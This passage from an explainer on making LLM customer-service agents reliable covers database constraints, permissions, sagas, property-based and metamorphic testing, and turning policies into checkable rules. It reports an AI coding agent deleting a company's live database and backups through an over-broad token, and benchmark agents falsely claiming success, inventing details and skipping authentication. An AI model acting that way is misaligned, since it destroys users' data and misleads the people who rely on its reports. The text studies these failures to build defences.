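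These errors may almost never happen by accident on a quiet website, but people can cause them deliberately. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes attacks in which an attacker sends simultaneous requests to exploit such weaknesses. A customer who wanted $120 back on a $100 order could open two chats and ask for $60 in each. This could work even if neither copy of the agent made a mistake in its own conversation.

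### Constraints supplied as text

Kalumin and Deshpande argue that agents make it more urgent to return constraints to the database. Application code lasts and people can review it, but agents increasingly write their own SQL for a single task and then discard it, along with any checks it contains. The database is the only part of the system that all these writers share.

To test how well models enforce constraints on their own, the researchers designed a small database of students, instructors and teaching content, with six constraints that the tables didn't declare. For example, no instructor could have more than five advisees, and no two people could have the same email address, even across the student and instructor tables. For each constraint, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL for one specific change, five times per model. They did this once without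 mentioning the constraints and once with all six in the prompt.

Without the constraints, none of the 60 responses contained any check. With them, the responses were as follows:

| Response | Trials |
|---|---|
| Makes the change only if a condition is true, and otherwise does nothing without an error | 40 |
| Checks the constraint first and raises an error if the change would violate it | 15 |
| Contains no check | 4 |
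| Empty | 1 |

Stating the constraints helped a great deal, since 55 of the 60 responses now included a check. But when the condition in the most common kind of check is false, the database still reports success, with zero rows changed. An agent that doesn't look at the number of rows may then tell a customer that her refund is on its way.

Most of the checks were also vulnerable to the two-refund problem. Only one of the 60 responses used the general solution, serialisable isolation with retries. Some used locks, which make other transactions wait. One response locked seven of the eight tables to add a single row, which would have delayed every other program that wrote to them. Others used locks that work only if all writers follow the same convention, and at least one response for the same constraint made the change without a lock.

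The test is too small to show how often a deployed agent would damage its data. It covered two models and one change per constraint. Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL without running it, and the models couldn't test their code either. The first half of the test is especially weak evidence, because a model can't know about a limit of five advisees that nobody has mentioned. But the argument for database constraints doesn't depend much on the exact rates, because a rule that relies on every writer taking the right lock fails as soon as one writer doesn't.

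The researchers' solution is a "constraint index", an extra structure that stores only what the database needs to check a condition across tables. Before a program adds a student, for example, it reserves the email address in an index that covers both students and instructors, so that two concurrent attempts to use the same address will conflict. In their tests, this was up to 2.41 times as fast as the better of the existing correct methods. They also propose a component that would test a new constraint by raising alerts before it starts blocking writes. The prototype assumes that every program uses the special operations that maintain the index. It doesn't yet stop an agent that writes to the tables directly, although such agents motivated the work.

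### Permissions and the PocketOS deletion

Constraints can't protect data if the agent can delete the whole database. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it on its own. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. With a single call, the agent deleted a storage volume that held both the database and its backups.

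Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Railway asked for no confirmation and that the newest surviving backup was three months old. PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. All three reports rely on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. Jacobs also quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The excessive permissions are easier to establish, because the deletion could not have succeeded without them.

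No key, CHECK condition or trigger could have prevented this, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database. If the token had worked only for its intended function, or only in the test environment, Railway would have rejected the call. The restriction would then have been capability-bound, since the model would have had no means of violating it. Backups in a separate account would have limited the damage. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), from July 2026, describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only some of the data, and Antipov also drew a lesson about unrestricted permissions.

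Permissions matter inside the database as well. Constraints restrict what the data may look like, but most don't require any particular data to exist. If the refund agent deleted every refund and then every order, the database would still satisfy rule 3, because there would be no orders left to have excessive refunds. The agent's account should therefore be able to insert refunds but not delete them. It also shouldn't be able to change the tables' definitions, because it could then drop a constraint.

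### What it means to commit a task

A refund usually involves the shop's database, which records it, a payment company, which transfers the money, and an email service, which informs the customer. A transaction in the shop's database covers only the record. If the transaction rolls back after the email has gone out, the database removes the record, but the customer has still been told about the refund.

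*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) extends the idea of a transaction to an agent's whole task. It defines an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps, each with the text given to the model, the model's action and the feedback from the environment. The task commits only if it meets its conditions and preserves all the invariants. Otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them.

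"Commit" has a weaker meaning in the data analysis system that Sun and colleagues built than in a database. A database commits only after evaluating every declared constraint on the new data. Their system decides whether to commit based on execution errors, a model's review of the work, and the model's confidence. They measure confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. If the evidence that the agent gathered barely changes the model's confidence in its code, the system treats the code as not based on that evidence and tries again.

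This is a sensible way to detect unsupported work, but a model can be confident and wrong. In a committed task, no warning signal crossed its threshold, but that doesn't prove the result is correct. In preliminary tests, the system performed 10.6% better than the best existing agents. That figure measures the quality of the analysis, not how often the system committed something invalid.

Rollback is easy for work like this, because the system can discard the files from a failed attempt. For actions in the outside world, *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses an older database pattern called a saga. Each step commits on its own and has a compensating step that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order. In the paper's example, an agent books a trip, and if the flight reservation fails,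 the system cancels the hotel and the train.

A saga for a refund might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the refund | Mark the refund as cancelled |
| 2 | Email a confirmation | Email a correction |
| 3 | Request the payment | Charge the customer again |

If the payment request fails, the system emails a correction and then cancels the record. But the customer may already have read the first email and spent the money she was expecting. The correction can compensate for the first email but can't roll it back. It would be better to request the payment first and send the email last, when nothing else can fail. This ordering doesn't work for tasks with more than one irreversible action, because only one can come last.

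Chang and Geng also accept weaker isolation, because each step commits before the saga is complete. Suppose the first step records a $60 refund on the $100 order, and the payment then fails. Until the system cancels the record, another copy of the agent would count the $60 and might refuse a refund the customer is owed. Such a refusal would not violate Rule 3.

A database can at least prevent premature emails. Once the payment succeeds, the refund tool records it and adds the confirmation to a table of outgoing messages in the same transaction. A separate program sends the messages in that table. If the transaction rolls back, the message disappears unsent. If it commits, the shop has both the record and a message to send, which satisfies most of rule 4. If the email program crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, the customer would receive a harmless second copy.

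### Valid but false data

A constraint can check whether data is permissible but not whether it is true. If the agent records a $60 refund for an item that "arrived broken", the database accepts it even if the customer said she had changed her mind. In Kalumin and Deshpande's test, some of the SQL contained placeholders instead of real values, without any warning, and they note that these would have silently corrupted the database.

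The database may also be correct while the agent's statement about it is false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task when the outcome is wrong. If the refund agent tells a customer it has issued a refund but never called the tool, the data hasn't changed and still satisfies every constraint.

Constraints also can't catch an agent that breaks Rule 1 by looking up an order without authenticating the customer, because the lookup writes nothing. The shop could use permissions instead. PostgreSQL, for example, can restrict a session to one customer's rows. If ordinary code sets that customer only after a successful identity check, an agent that skips the check will find no orders. This works by recording part of the history in the state, as in the bank example with the variable for showing a card. But the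 developer has to do this separately for each rule about procedure, and some steps, such as asking a customer to confirm a cancellation, may leave no record in the database.

### Correct outcomes, incorrect procedures

Benchmarks that grade an agent mainly by the final database have the same limitation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state by violating the required procedure. Several groups have measured how common this is, but their headline figures are easy to misread.

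*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge recorded runs against them. The paper applies it to 424 runs from tau²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the benchmark's full reward in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of them. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel duplicate flight bookings. The agent received full reward because it cancelled the right two, but it didn't check afterward that the cancellations had gone through, and it wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call.

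The policy prohibits an agent from combining a tool call with text to the customer. Breaches of this rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations and occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. Only 12 runs obeyed it, so at least 46 of the 58 fully rewarded runs broke it. Nearly all of the 48 runs behind the 83% therefore include this violation, which most customers would never notice. Some of those runs also had more serious faults, but the 83% doesn't show how many.

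The judge seems reasonably accurate. People checked 13 violations it had flagged and found no false alarms, but the sample was small and came from one setting. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can count one mistake twice when rules overlap. This affects the total number of violations but not the 83%, which counts each run once.

Xiao and colleagues studied the same benchmark with ContrAgent, which checks fixed rules without a language model. They used 37 rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that require facts from the database. Their joint score is the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts without breaking any of these rules. For Claude 3.7, the results were as follows:

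| Setting | Correct in all four attempts | Joint score | Joint score without the rule on text and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

Almost the whole loss in retail came from one formatting rule, so a score of 0% in every setting doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can't follow procedures at all. Claude 3.7 had the lowest joint score of the four models in retail, but without that rule it would have had the highest. GPT-4.1, the next best at completing tasks, got only 52.6% of them right in all four attempts, so its joint score couldn't have reached 59% even with no violations.

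A model with a high overall score can also have a serious fault. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the prescribed workflow, against 59.2 for Claude and 63.7 for GPT-4.1, but it was the only one of the three that skipped required authentication, which it did seven times. A shop would probably prefer an agent that often combines text with a tool call to one that sometimes changes a stranger's account. The developer therefore needs the violation rate for each rule and some idea of how much harm a violation does. The simplest way to enforce the formatting rule may be to have the runtime hold back any text that arrives with a tool call.

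These models are old, and newer ones may follow the formatting rule more reliably. Cao and colleagues tested models from 2025 on the original tau-bench and found more substantial violations. They counted a success as corrupt if the agent broke the policy, misstated the policy or the data, claimed actions it hadn't taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 76% to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. A language model made the judgments, but the researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and confirmed about 95%.

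They also found faults in the benchmark. In some runs, the simulated customer confirmed a request and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, and the benchmark counted some of these runs as successes by accident.

Many of the corrupt successes involved what the agent said. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then never made the tool call. For Mistral-Large-3, 55% of the violations in the airline setting were false statements about data or policy, such as wrong refund amounts or invented flight details. A database constraint can't prevent such statements, because they don't change any stored data.

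## What can property-based testing show about behaviour that varies between runs?

A database constraint can reject a bad write, but it can't show how often the agent will wrongly refuse a refund, or whether its answer would have changed if the customer had a different name. To find out, a developer has to run the agent many times and examine what it does. In an ordinary test, the developer picks one order and one request and writes down the expected result. In property-based testing, the developer instead states a general condition, and a program searches for cases that break it.

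### Properties, generators and counterexamples

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. The developer writes a property, which should be true for every valid input, and a generator, which produces random valid inputs. The library tries many inputs and reports any that make the property false.

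Suppose a bug makes the shop's refund tool compare each refund with the amount paid but ignore earlier refunds. The property to test is that rule 3, refunded ≤ paid, holds after any series of requests. The library generates an order of $312 and refund requests for $95, $240, $17 and $130. The tool accepts the first two, which total $335, so the property is false.

The library then simplifies this counterexample, a step called shrinking. It removes a request or lowers a number, runs the test again, and keeps the change if the property still fails. Here it could drop the last two requests and then lower the amounts to an order of $1 with two refunds of $1. A developer who sees that case will probably find the bug at once.

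Both libraries also support stateful testing, in which the generator produces a sequence of operations, such as placing an order, cancelling it, issuing a refund or changing the price. The library checks the property after each operation and shrinks any failing sequence. This helps find bugs that appear only after a particular series of operations. Unlike the two-step proof for the bank account, it covers only the sequences that the library tries.

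Sometimes a property-based test fails on a correct program because the property is wrong. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python packages and writes property-based tests for them. One test required the date of Easter to be a Sunday. It failed for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the agent's bug reports, they judged 56% valid.

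That project used an agent to test ordinary software. Testing the agent itself is harder because the same input can produce different behaviour each time.

### A test for the refund agent

A property-based test of rules 2 and 3 could look like this:

```
generate
  paid             $1 to $500
  earlier_refunds  0 to 3 refunds, totalling at most paid
  method           credit card, PayPal or gift card
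  wanted_method    the same method, an existing gift card,
                   or an account not on record
  wanted_amount    $1 to twice the amount paid
  message          a request that states these wishes

property
  for every refund the agent proposes:
    total refunded, including this one, <= paid
    and the money goes to method or an existing gift card
```

The property applies to the refunds that the agent proposes, before the refund tool or the database checks them. If the developer tested only the final database, a correct constraint would make every run pass, whether or not the model had proposed invalid refunds. Testing the database is still useful for checking that the constraint works.

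An agent that refuses every request would pass, so the developer also needs a property that requires a refund whenever the request is permitted. Even hundreds of successful runs will be weak evidence if most of the generated customers fail the identity check, because the agent will rarely have to decide whether to give a refund.

Messages are harder to generate than numbers. Fixed templates cover few of the ways people write. A language model can produce more variety, but it may change the facts, for example by turning "it arrived broken" into "it broke". The test's expected result would then be wrong.

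### The oracle problem

Checking the two properties requires only a comparison with the order's record, but many decisions have no such record. For example, two experienced managers might disagree about whether to refund a customer who says that a jacket looks "cheaper than in the photo". Testers call a procedure that determines the right answer an oracle, and the lack of one is the oracle problem. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists this problem among the main difficulties of testing language models, along with randomness and open-ended output.

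Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, needs no oracle because it compares outputs on related inputs. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so a program that gives different results for 1.3 and π − 1.3 must be wrong about at least one of them. This equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a known way.

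Rule 5, that the decision does not depend on the customer's name or phrasing, is already a metamorphic relation. To test it, a developer changes the name in Mia Garcia's request about the jacket to John Miller and checks whether the agent makes the same decision. The developer doesn't need to know whether the jacket deserves a refund.

The two inputs must differ only in ways that are irrelevant under the rule. If the developer changes the name in the message but not in the customer's record, the identity check will fail and the agent will be right to refuse. Phrasing is harder to vary without changing a relevant fact. "The strap was torn when I opened the box" and "I tore the strap when I opened the box" use nearly the same words, but only the first describes a faulty product.

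The developer must also define "the same decision", and the violation rate can depend heavily on that definition. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) changed the instructions or the scene for robots controlled by a learned model and compared their behaviour at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, every relation tended to produce high violation rates, and the rates fell as the definition became looser. For rule 5 the choice is fairly easy, because the refund call contains the amount and the payment method, which the test can compare. If "the same" also covered the wording of the reply, almost every pair would fail.

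A metamorphic relation can detect inconsistency but not a consistent mistake. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy rule 5 perfectly.

### Why no single run can settle rule 5

Monitors for rules 1 to 4 check for runs that break the rule. This works for any requirement that can be judged one run at a time, where the agent complies if every run is acceptable. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider showed that some important requirements don't have this form. They called the wider class hyperproperties, or properties across runs, which are conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce.

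Rule 5 is a property across runs, so a monitor that judges each run separately can't decide it, however much of the run it records. To prove this, suppose there were a set of acceptable runs such that an agent satisfied rule 5 exactly when all its runs were in the set. An agent that grants every request satisfies the rule, so the set must contain every run in which a request is granted. It must also contain every run with a refusal, because an agent that refuses every request satisfies the rule too. But then an agent that grants John's request and refuses Mia's identical one has both its runs in the set, even though it breaks rule 5, so no such set can exist.

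Non-interference is an older example from computer security. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed it in 1982 as a definition of keeping a secret. It requires that what an outsider can observe stays the same when only the secret changes. For example, an order might have an internal note with the largest goodwill payment the shop would accept. If the agent offers the customer $40, you can't tell from the log of that conversation whether the offer depended on the note. A tester has to change the note, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the offer changes. Rule 5 has the same structure, with the customer's name in place of the secret.

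A monitor could check rule 5 if it could compare more than one run. For each real request, the shop could run a second copy of the agent on the same request with a different name, and pass the case to a person if the decisions differed. This would roughly double the cost and cover only the names the shop tried.

Shops also want an agent to behave the same in use as it did in testing. This too is a property across runs, but tests can sample only the testing side of that comparison, because any run the developer arranges is a test. If two agents act identically in the test environment but one gives larger refunds to real customers, every test will give the same result for both. The cause could be mundane, such as test customers who write more clearly than real ones, but training can also teach a model to exploit its tests. The shop can replay logged requests in the test environment and compare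 the decisions. This helps with the kinds of requests already in the log, but the shop gets the evidence only after the agent has been in use.

### How many runs are enough?

Because a model's output is partly random, one successful run proves little. Suppose the agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this probability to 5%:

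(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a bound with 95% confidence.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

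With a bound of 1%, a shop with 10,000 refund conversations a month could still have 100 violations a month. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Rule 5 needs even more runs, because the agent may treat one customer differently from another by chance. If it grants a certain request 90% of the time regardless of the name, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For such an agent, rule 5 has to mean that, on the same facts, the probability of each decision is the same for every name. A single pair with different outcomes doesn't prove a violation. The tester needs to know how often the decision differs between runs with different names and between runs with identical inputs.

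If the agent grants John's request 90% of the time and Mia's 80%, a standard formula shows that a tester needs about 215 runs with each name to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rates are 90% and 89%, the tester needs about 16,000 runs with each name. Any test that a shop is likely to pay for can therefore miss small differences in treatment.

### What the bound covers

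The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the developer draws 300 requests at random from the shop's real traffic, the bound covers that traffic. If the developer instead runs ten requests 30 times each, the 300 runs provide a lot of evidence about those ten requests but little about any others.

Suppose the agent always breaks rule 2 when a customer writes in Portuguese, and one real request in 500 is in Portuguese. A test with only English messages could run a million times without a violation, although the true violation rate across real requests is 0.2%. For a customer who discovers and exploits this weakness, the rate is 100%.

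The bound also applies only to the version of the agent the developer tested. A new prompt, tool description or model can change the rate, and the provider of a rented model may update it without notice. A constraint in the refund tool's code has neither limitation, so sampling is best kept for rules that code can't enforce.

### How chance complicates shrinking

Shrinking depends on a failing input failing every time. Suppose an agent breaks rule 2 in 5% of runs on a long message. The library removes a sentence and runs the test once. Even if the sentence was irrelevant, the agent will comply 95% of the time, so the library will usually put the sentence back as if it were needed to trigger the failure. Hypothesis reports a test as flaky if a failure disappears when it runs the same input again.

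The developer could run each shortened version many times, but ruling out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a violation. Testing 40 shortened versions could therefore take over 2,000 runs. The violation rate may also fall gradually as the message gets shorter, leaving no clear point at which the failure disappears.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping the model's output the same in every run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model with prepared responses, which makes a test repeatable. If a recorded series of tool calls led to an excessive refund, the developer can replay the calls against the refund tool and shrink the series as usual. Replaying the calls can reveal a bug in the program around the model, but it can't show which words in a customer's message led the model to make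 them.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A single success or failure may be due to chance, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) gives a test three possible results. The developer chooses a required success rate, runs the agent n times, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

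Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs:

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test that compared 90% with 85% would have passed the agent after 50 runs, even though the true rate could still have been 80%. Bhardwaj recommends that a person review an inconclusive result before the shop releases the new version.

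AgentAssay can also decide after each run whether to continue testing, using a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose an acceptable agent succeeds 90% of the time and an unacceptable one 80%. The test keeps a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better the results fit the unacceptable rate than the acceptable one. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. With a 5% risk of rejecting an acceptable agent and a 10% risk of accepting an unacceptable one, the agent fails when the ratio reaches 18 and passes when it falls to 0.105. An agent therefore fails the test if its first five runs fail, and passes if its first 20 succeed.

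The theorems about these methods are mostly classical statistics applied to agents. One states that an agent below the required success rate will pass at most 5% of the time. Another states that Wald's method needs fewer runs on average than any other sequential test with the same error rates. Both assume that the runs are independent and that the agent's success rate stays constant. Bhardwaj notes that these assumptions can fail if a provider reuses stored responses or updates the model during the test.

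The measured savings are much weaker evidence. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's method needed 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%, across four models and three kinds of tasks. But the agents succeeded in every run, and the method always stops after the same number of runs when there are no failures, which explains why the number didn't vary. For an agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, Bhardwaj calculates a saving of 52%. That calculation uses 109 runs as the size of a fixed-size test, but the formula it cites gives about 190 for the same values.

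AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of the runs, such as which tools the agent used and how long its output was. According to the paper, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes, while comparing success rates detected none. Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberately introduced faults to a later version, so the paper doesn't show how many of these detections were real changes rather than false alarms. The runs were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, much less than a typical conversation about a refund.

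The paper's largest figure, a saving of 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs without making new ones. Recorded runs are enough for checking an agent's past behaviour against a contract, but testing a new version of the agent requires new runs, according to one of the paper's theorems. Recorded runs are also poorly suited to testing rule 5, since a shop's log will rarely contain two requests identical except for the name.

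### Experiments on language models

Few published experiments test agents that use tools in this way. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) comes closest to the refund agent. It gave agents 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, then changed their wording without changing the goal. The strongest changes included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through a request. The benchmark checked whether the final data met the same goal, rather than comparing the agents' replies.

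Agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the strongest changes. Each figure covers 160 runs, so failures rose from 5 to 19. GPT-4o's success rate fell similarly, from 95% to 88.8%. Both models are now old, and the runs repeat the same 20 tasks, so the figures are weak evidence about other tasks. The comparison is still useful because, without it, an agent with 5 failures in 160 runs might have seemed nearly ready for release.

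Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested language models that judge how well human staff in contact centres handle calls. They took 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that should not affect the judgment, such as the employee's name, how formally the employee spoke, or a note about past performance. A second model checked that each changed transcript kept its meaning. The researchers then counted how often the answer to a yes-or-no question changed, such as whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern.

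Across 18 models, the average rate of changed judgments ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Notes about past performance had the largest effect, up to 16.4%. Larger models were generally more consistent, but more accurate models weren't necessarily fairer. The rates include any changes that would occur if a model judged the same transcript twice, so chance may explain some of them. The models in this study only graded conversations, whereas the refund agent has to conduct them.

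De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, included unchanged inputs as a baseline. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions. The most consistent model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave a stable response in 79.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B. A response counted as stable if its textual similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05, but two solutions can have similar wording and different final answers. Hermes-4-70B's responses were closer to the reference solutions on average than Qwen3-30B-A3B's, so a more consistent model isn't necessarily a better one. One of the eight versions added a contrasting scenario, which the researchers acknowledge does not strictly preserve the meaning.

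*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), the paper closest in subject to rule 5, tests how GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini decide bank complaints, and includes a prompt for rewriting a complaint in the style of a persona. The models can choose no action, a correction without payment, or compensation. They are told that banks pay compensation in only 3% of cases. If a model kept to that rate for two personas, its decisions about compensation could differ in at most 6% of pairs of the same complaint. A difference in 3% of pairs would mean that half of the customers who received compensation as one persona would have been refused it as the other. When favourable decisions are rare, a tester should therefore report the share of them that changed, as well as the share of all decisions that did.

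### What to do about a violation

When an ordinary program fails a test, the developer can look for the faulty line. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that when a language model fails a metamorphic test, the cause may lie in billions of weights. The same research group ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, using a tool described in detail in *LLMORPH* (Cho and Ruberto, 2026). The tool automatically creates related inputs for 36 metamorphic relations, so inconsistencies are now easy to find but still difficult to correct.

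Instructing the model to ignore names and style may help only a little. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found only modest improvements from explicit instructions to be fair. A shop can do better with names by keeping them from the model. The runtime can check the customer's identity in ordinary code and replace the name with a number wherever it appears. If it catches every occurrence, including those in email addresses and signatures, the name can't affect the decision, and the shop doesn't need thousands of runs to confirm this.

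The developer can't remove phrasing so easily, because the message also contains the facts. The shop could have one model fill in a form with the product, the fault and the date, and a second model decide from the form alone. Two customers with identical forms would then have the same chance of a refund. But the first model might record "damaged on arrival" for a customer who writes fluently and "damaged" for one who doesn't, so the developer would have to test that step for the same kind of bias.

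## How much of a written policy can be turned into checkable rules?

Constraints, monitors and tests all check exact rules, but a shop usually starts with a policy in prose. Somebody has to translate it into exact rules, and any mistake in the translation affects every check that relies on it. Turning Rule 2 into a formula takes several decisions, even though the rule looks exact. It allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

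### Formalising one sentence

The developer needs predicates that a program can evaluate. Three are enough for rule 2:

- *refund(o, m, t)*: at step t of the conversation, the agent refunds order o to account m.
- *paid(o, m)*: the record of order o lists m as a payment method.
- *card(m, o, t)*: at step t, m is a gift card of the customer who placed order o.

The last predicate already adds something to the manager's sentence, which doesn't mention whose gift card it must be.

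The developer also has to choose quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is". *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for verifying agents' plans, gives an example formula requiring that for every call that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call that looked up the same reservation. The formula sets no condition on the lookup's result, so a lookup that returned an error would satisfy it.

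Rule 2 refers to "the original payment method", but an order can have more than one. Suppose a customer paid for an $80 order with $50 from a gift card and $30 from a credit card. If the formula only requires refunds to go to one of the order's payment methods, the agent can refund all $80 to the credit card, turning $50 of store credit into cash. To prevent this, the formula must also limit the total refunds to each account to the amount paid from it.

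The sentence has no exceptions, but a customer may have closed her credit card since the purchase. The developer can write an exception for closed cards, which requires another predicate and a decision about where the money should go. Alternatively, the refund tool can block the refund and pass the case to an employee.

Data may also be missing. If the shop imported an order from an older system without its payment method, *paid(o, m)* is neither true nor false, and the developer has to decide whether the check should allow the refund. Often a software default determines the outcome without anyone noticing. In SQL, for example, a CHECK condition that compares a missing value evaluates to "unknown", and the database accepts the row. For refunds, it is safer to block the call and ask a person.

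The word "existing" is the hardest part, because the sentence doesn't specify when the gift card must exist. Here are two formal readings:

∀o, m, t [ refund(o, m, t) → paid(o, m) ∨ card(m, o, t) ]

∀o, m, t [ refund(o, m, t) → paid(o, m) ∨ card(m, o, 0) ]

The looser reading requires the gift card to exist when the refund is made, while the stricter one requires it to exist at step 0, when the conversation starts. Suppose Mia Garcia returns a jacket that she bought with a credit card and asks for store credit. The agent creates a gift card for her at step 4 and refunds the jacket to it at step 5. The looser reading allows this refund and the stricter one forbids it.

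Both readings fit the manager's words, so only she can say which one she meant. If she wanted to keep money from going to strangers, the looser reading is enough, because the new card belongs to Mia. If she wanted to stop the agent from issuing new gift cards, the shop needs the stricter reading, which also requires a record of when each card was created. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests monitors on recorded attacks, similarly concludes that a monitor's usefulness depends at least as much on the data in the trace as on the language of its rules.

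### What ordinary code can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a whole policy ordinary code can enforce. They needed policies with requirements exact enough to verify, but these were rare. Of 80 agent security or safety benchmarks, 49 gave the agent no such requirements, and another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word.

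Only five benchmarks had verifiable rules for an agent as a whole, and four of them were about customer service. The researchers chose tau²-bench, the most widely used of those four, and CAR-bench, the fifth, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They treated each sentence of the two benchmarks' policies as a candidate requirement.

To cover a third field, the researchers wrote a policy for MedAgentBench, in which agents work with electronic medical records. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules for it. An automated hazard analysis run on GPT-5 then suggested 5,138 more requirements, which they sampled, merged and split to produce 38.

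They excluded sentences that only give information, such as what a user's profile contains, and requirements that the agent's behaviour can't fulfil. They then judged by hand whether any of six kinds of code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Benchmark | Candidates | In scope | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
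| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods are enough for most of the enforceable requirements. A check on a tool call's arguments, like the one for rule 2, can enforce 81% of them in tau²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. Three other simple methods bring the total to 88 of the 93: restricting the format of the model's output, having fixed code ask the user for confirmation, and replacing the model's message with a template. The other five requirements, all medical, need temporal logic or a way to track where information goes.

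Hong and colleagues found four themes among the 33 requirements that code probably can't enforce:

- *Manner.* A medical assistant should remain neutral, for example.
- *Invention.* The agent shouldn't give information that came from neither the user nor a tool.
- *Procedure.* An airline agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. These steps take place in conversation, so no tool call marks them.
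- *Common sense.* The agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in many ways.

A developer can make some of these requirements enforceable by changing them. The researchers suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can easily check this, but a customer who writes "I want something for the delay" would get nothing. The agent could still promise compensation in a message, because the check only covers the tools.

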